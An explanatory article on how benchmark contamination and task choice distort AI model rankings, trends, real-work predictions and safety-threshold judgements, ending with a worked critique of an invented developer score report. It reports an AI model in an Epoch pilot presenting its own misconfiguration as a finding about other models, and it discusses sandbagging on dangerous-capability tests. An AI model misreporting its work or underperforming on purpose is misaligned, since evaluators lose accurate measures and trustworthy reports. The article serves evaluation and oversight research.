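Zhang and Hardt tested 18 existing benchmarks and found that the more model rankings differed between a benchmark's tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its overall ranking. A benchmark made of near-identical tasks would be very stable, but would provide little more information than a single task.

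Which current model leads depends on the choice of tasks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164.

Rankings are also easiest to influence when scores are close. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that a model already near the top may need to improve on only a few tasks to change its rank. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) studied leaderboards built from votes between pairs of models and could replace the leader by changing less than 1 per cent of the votes. They picked those votes for maximum effect, so the same number of random errors would matter much less.

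A claim that one model ranks above another is safest when their scores are far apart and the order holds on several tests. When scores are close, evaluators can give a range of ranks, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) recommends. That range covers chance variation but not differences in how much each model was exposed to the benchmark during training.

### Trends

A trend in scores can be accurate even when the scores themselves are far off. On ImageNet, a 10-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 11 points on the new one. But a change in exposure between models distorts the trend. If ability (C) rises from 60 to 66 and the inflation from exposure (G) rises from 2 to 6 across a developer's models, the score rises by 10 points, 4 more than ability.

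Ageing tests can also hide progress. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the power of a test item to separate the leading models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c the ability of the leading models and z the item's exposure, from 0 to 1. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. An item whose difficulty matches ability but has z = 0.4 has lost 40 per cent of its power, and an item that every leading model solves has lost nearly all of it. Saturation thus flattens a trend while growing exposure steepens it, so a trend could look steady because the two errors offset each other.

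The graduate-level GPQA questions in Soofi S show that difficulty does little to protect items from leaking. Esposito and Zhang expect hard items to leak less because specialists write them and fewer copies circulate, and that may hold on average.

To support a claim about a trend, an evaluator should rerun the earlier models on the current tasks with the current software. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a test that measures the share of freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best result rose from 2.5 per cent at the test's release to 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. But the newer models also ran with stronger agent software, so the software may account for some of the rise.

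### Checking a score against real work

An evaluator can also check whether a benchmark score predicts something outside the benchmark, such as how much of a model's work a reviewer would accept. Educational testers call this outside measure a criterion. The evaluator measures the criterion for a range of models, preferably including some with no exposure to the benchmark, and looks at how far each model falls from the general relationship between score and criterion.

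Suppose unexposed models follow the line

work accepted = 0.8 × benchmark score − 10

A model that scores 80 should then have 54 per cent of its work accepted. If only 44 per cent is accepted, the benchmark score is 12.5 points higher than that acceptance rate would predict. The model may have been exposed to the benchmark during training, or the work may need skills the benchmark never tested.

The criterion has to be independent of the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared an agent leaderboard with outside tests after removing the leaderboard's own small version of SWE-bench Verified, because similar tasks on both sides would have made the two agree. The comparison required at least six models in common. Six is very few, since a rank correlation across six models has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

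Benchmark scores often predict performance on other tasks poorly. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared models' rankings on common-sense tests with their rankings on practical tasks, and found that a model's rank typically differed by six or seven places between the two.

Epoch AI gave models tasks that its employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standard it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100 per cent means that Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 per cent.

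That doesn't mean that models can do 65 per cent of the work. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those submissions if a person had handed them in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two that top its own index of benchmarks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. A high place on the index shows that a model is ahead of other models, but it doesn't show that the model's work is good enough to use.

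Falling short of the standard doesn't show that the leaders' benchmark scores contain exposure gain. Many of Epoch's tasks call for judgement, and in October the models did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. The standard also comes from a single organisation, and a model can do well on one kind of work and badly on another. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. A buyer should therefore pick the criterion closest to the work they need done.

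Even a good criterion needs a stable set of tasks. Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it makes sense if the goal is to find out what models still can't do, but it lowers the average score. A model averaging 65 on ten tasks would average 68 if Epoch put back an eleventh that the model does perfectly.

### Safety thresholds

Developers also use scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI acknowledged in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use.

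The direction of the error depends on the test. Suppose the danger line on a test of biological weapons knowledge is 70. A model with C = 62 and G = 12 scores 74, so the developer adds safeguards it may not need. If the same model had scored 66, the developer could be fairly confident that its ability was below the line, because exposure normally only raises a score. A low score can still mislead if the model refused the questions, had poor tools or deliberately underperformed.

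But here the developer should subtract only the part of G that comes from remembering particular questions, because those points don't indicate any added danger. G also includes the benefit of practising the task, and practice at planning dangerous experiments makes a model more useful to an attacker.

Training on a test of safe conduct has the opposite effect and is more worrying, because it can make a model look safer than it is. A model might refuse 97 per cent of the harmful requests in a public test because its training included them, but only 80 per cent of new ones. If the pass mark were 95 per cent, the developer would release a model that should have failed.

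Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built. Such comparisons can depend heavily on the choice of tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers under different tests and scoring methods. Gemma-2-IT was always among the three safest, but one model tuned for finance moved across nine places. Rankings were least stable in the middle, where people are most likely to need a fine comparison.

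A baseline can also lead evaluators to wrongly suspect a model of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. One warning sign is a score well below those of similar models. In the first example, exposure to the benchmark raised the group's average to 84. The unexposed model, with C = 75, scores 9 points lower and so appears to be sandbagging, even though it is more capable.

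New questions help distinguish an unexposed model from a sandbagging one. The unexposed model should match or outscore the other models on them, while the sandbagging model will probably still underperform. Extra training is less informative because it could raise either model's score, by giving the unexposed model practice or by bringing out the sandbagging model's hidden ability.

### What evaluators should disclose

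Readers can make these checks only if developers say how they handled exposure. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes filters for exact matches, near matches and canary strings, but also reports that reworded questions from the AIME mathematics competition got past them, so readers know to distrust the model's AIME score.

Official guidance is still being drafted. In January 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, issued a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on another draft, about uplift, which usually means how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. In an uplift study, the people working without the system provide the baseline. Tasks that had leaked into the system's training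 data would still inflate the result, because only the group using the system would benefit.

In July, a ten-member international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, gives more specific advice. It recommends that benchmark designers define the ability they want to measure, prepare for contamination, use statistics when comparing models and justify their claims about what the test measures.

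Disclosing test items can let them into training data. Esposito and Zhang argue that publishing a benchmark's procedures makes it more valid but publishing its items makes it less valid, and they favour protected items under independent governance. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a similar approach that NIST is trying, a platform that grades models on data it doesn't share. Outsiders were able to look for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but they can't do so when the items are private. Independent auditors with access to the items would reduce that problem.

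### An invented score report

Suppose a developer publishes this report on a new model, X.

| Subject | What the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Coding | X solves 80 per cent of coding tasks (a public test of 500) |
| Rank | X is the best of 12 models; the next scores 78 |
| Progress | X is 12 points better than last year's model, which scored 68 |
| Dangerous biology | X scores 61 on 200 questions; six experts averaged 75, so X is below the danger line |
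| Safe conduct | X answers 1 per cent of 400 public harmful requests unsafely, down from 4 |
| Training data | We removed benchmark data from training |

An appendix gives results on 250 newly written coding tasks, with every model running on the same software.

| Model | Public tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 71 |
| Next-best model | 78 | 72 |
| Last year's model | 68 | 63 |
| Older, unexposed model | 52 | 49 |

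**"Solves 80 per cent of coding tasks."** The evidence supports a claim that X solves about 71 per cent of new tasks of this kind, with a standard error of 3 points. X scored 9 points lower on the new tasks than on the public ones, and the unexposed model scored 3 points lower, so exposure may have added about 6 points to X's public score. The standard error of that estimate is 5 points, so the gain could also be close to zero. The 71 per cent figure still includes whatever X gained by practising similar tasks, which a customer can count as ability if their own tasks look like these.

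The scores do not support the claim that X is "the best of 12 models." Its 2-point lead on 500 tasks is within chance variation, and so is its closest competitor's 1-point lead on the new tasks. The developer could say that the two models are level.

**"12 points better than last year's model."** X is probably better. It scores 8 points higher on the new tasks, with a standard error of about 4, so it's fairly safe to say that X improved but not by how much. The comparison is possible because the developer reran the old model on the same software, as the appendix reports.

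Exposure to the benchmark in training doesn't weaken the claim that X is **"below the danger line"**, since it would normally have pushed the score up towards the line. The human baseline is a weaker point. If the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12, their average has a standard error of 5, and with the model's sampling error included, the 14-point margin is a little over two standard errors. Before relying on the claim, a reader should ask whether the developer tested a version of X that doesn't refuse such questions, and what it did to check for sandbagging.

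**"Down from 4 per cent."** X gave unsafe answers to 4 of these 400 requests, and last year's model gave unsafe answers to 16. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But if the requests became public after last year's model finished training, only X could have trained on them, which could explain its lower score. Showing that X behaves more safely would require new requests, and the appendix has none.

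**"We removed benchmark data from training."** Readers cannot check this claim as stated, and the drop on new coding tasks gives some reason to doubt that the removal was complete. The developer should state the matching rule, how many items it caught from each test, the training data's cutoff date, and each test's release date.
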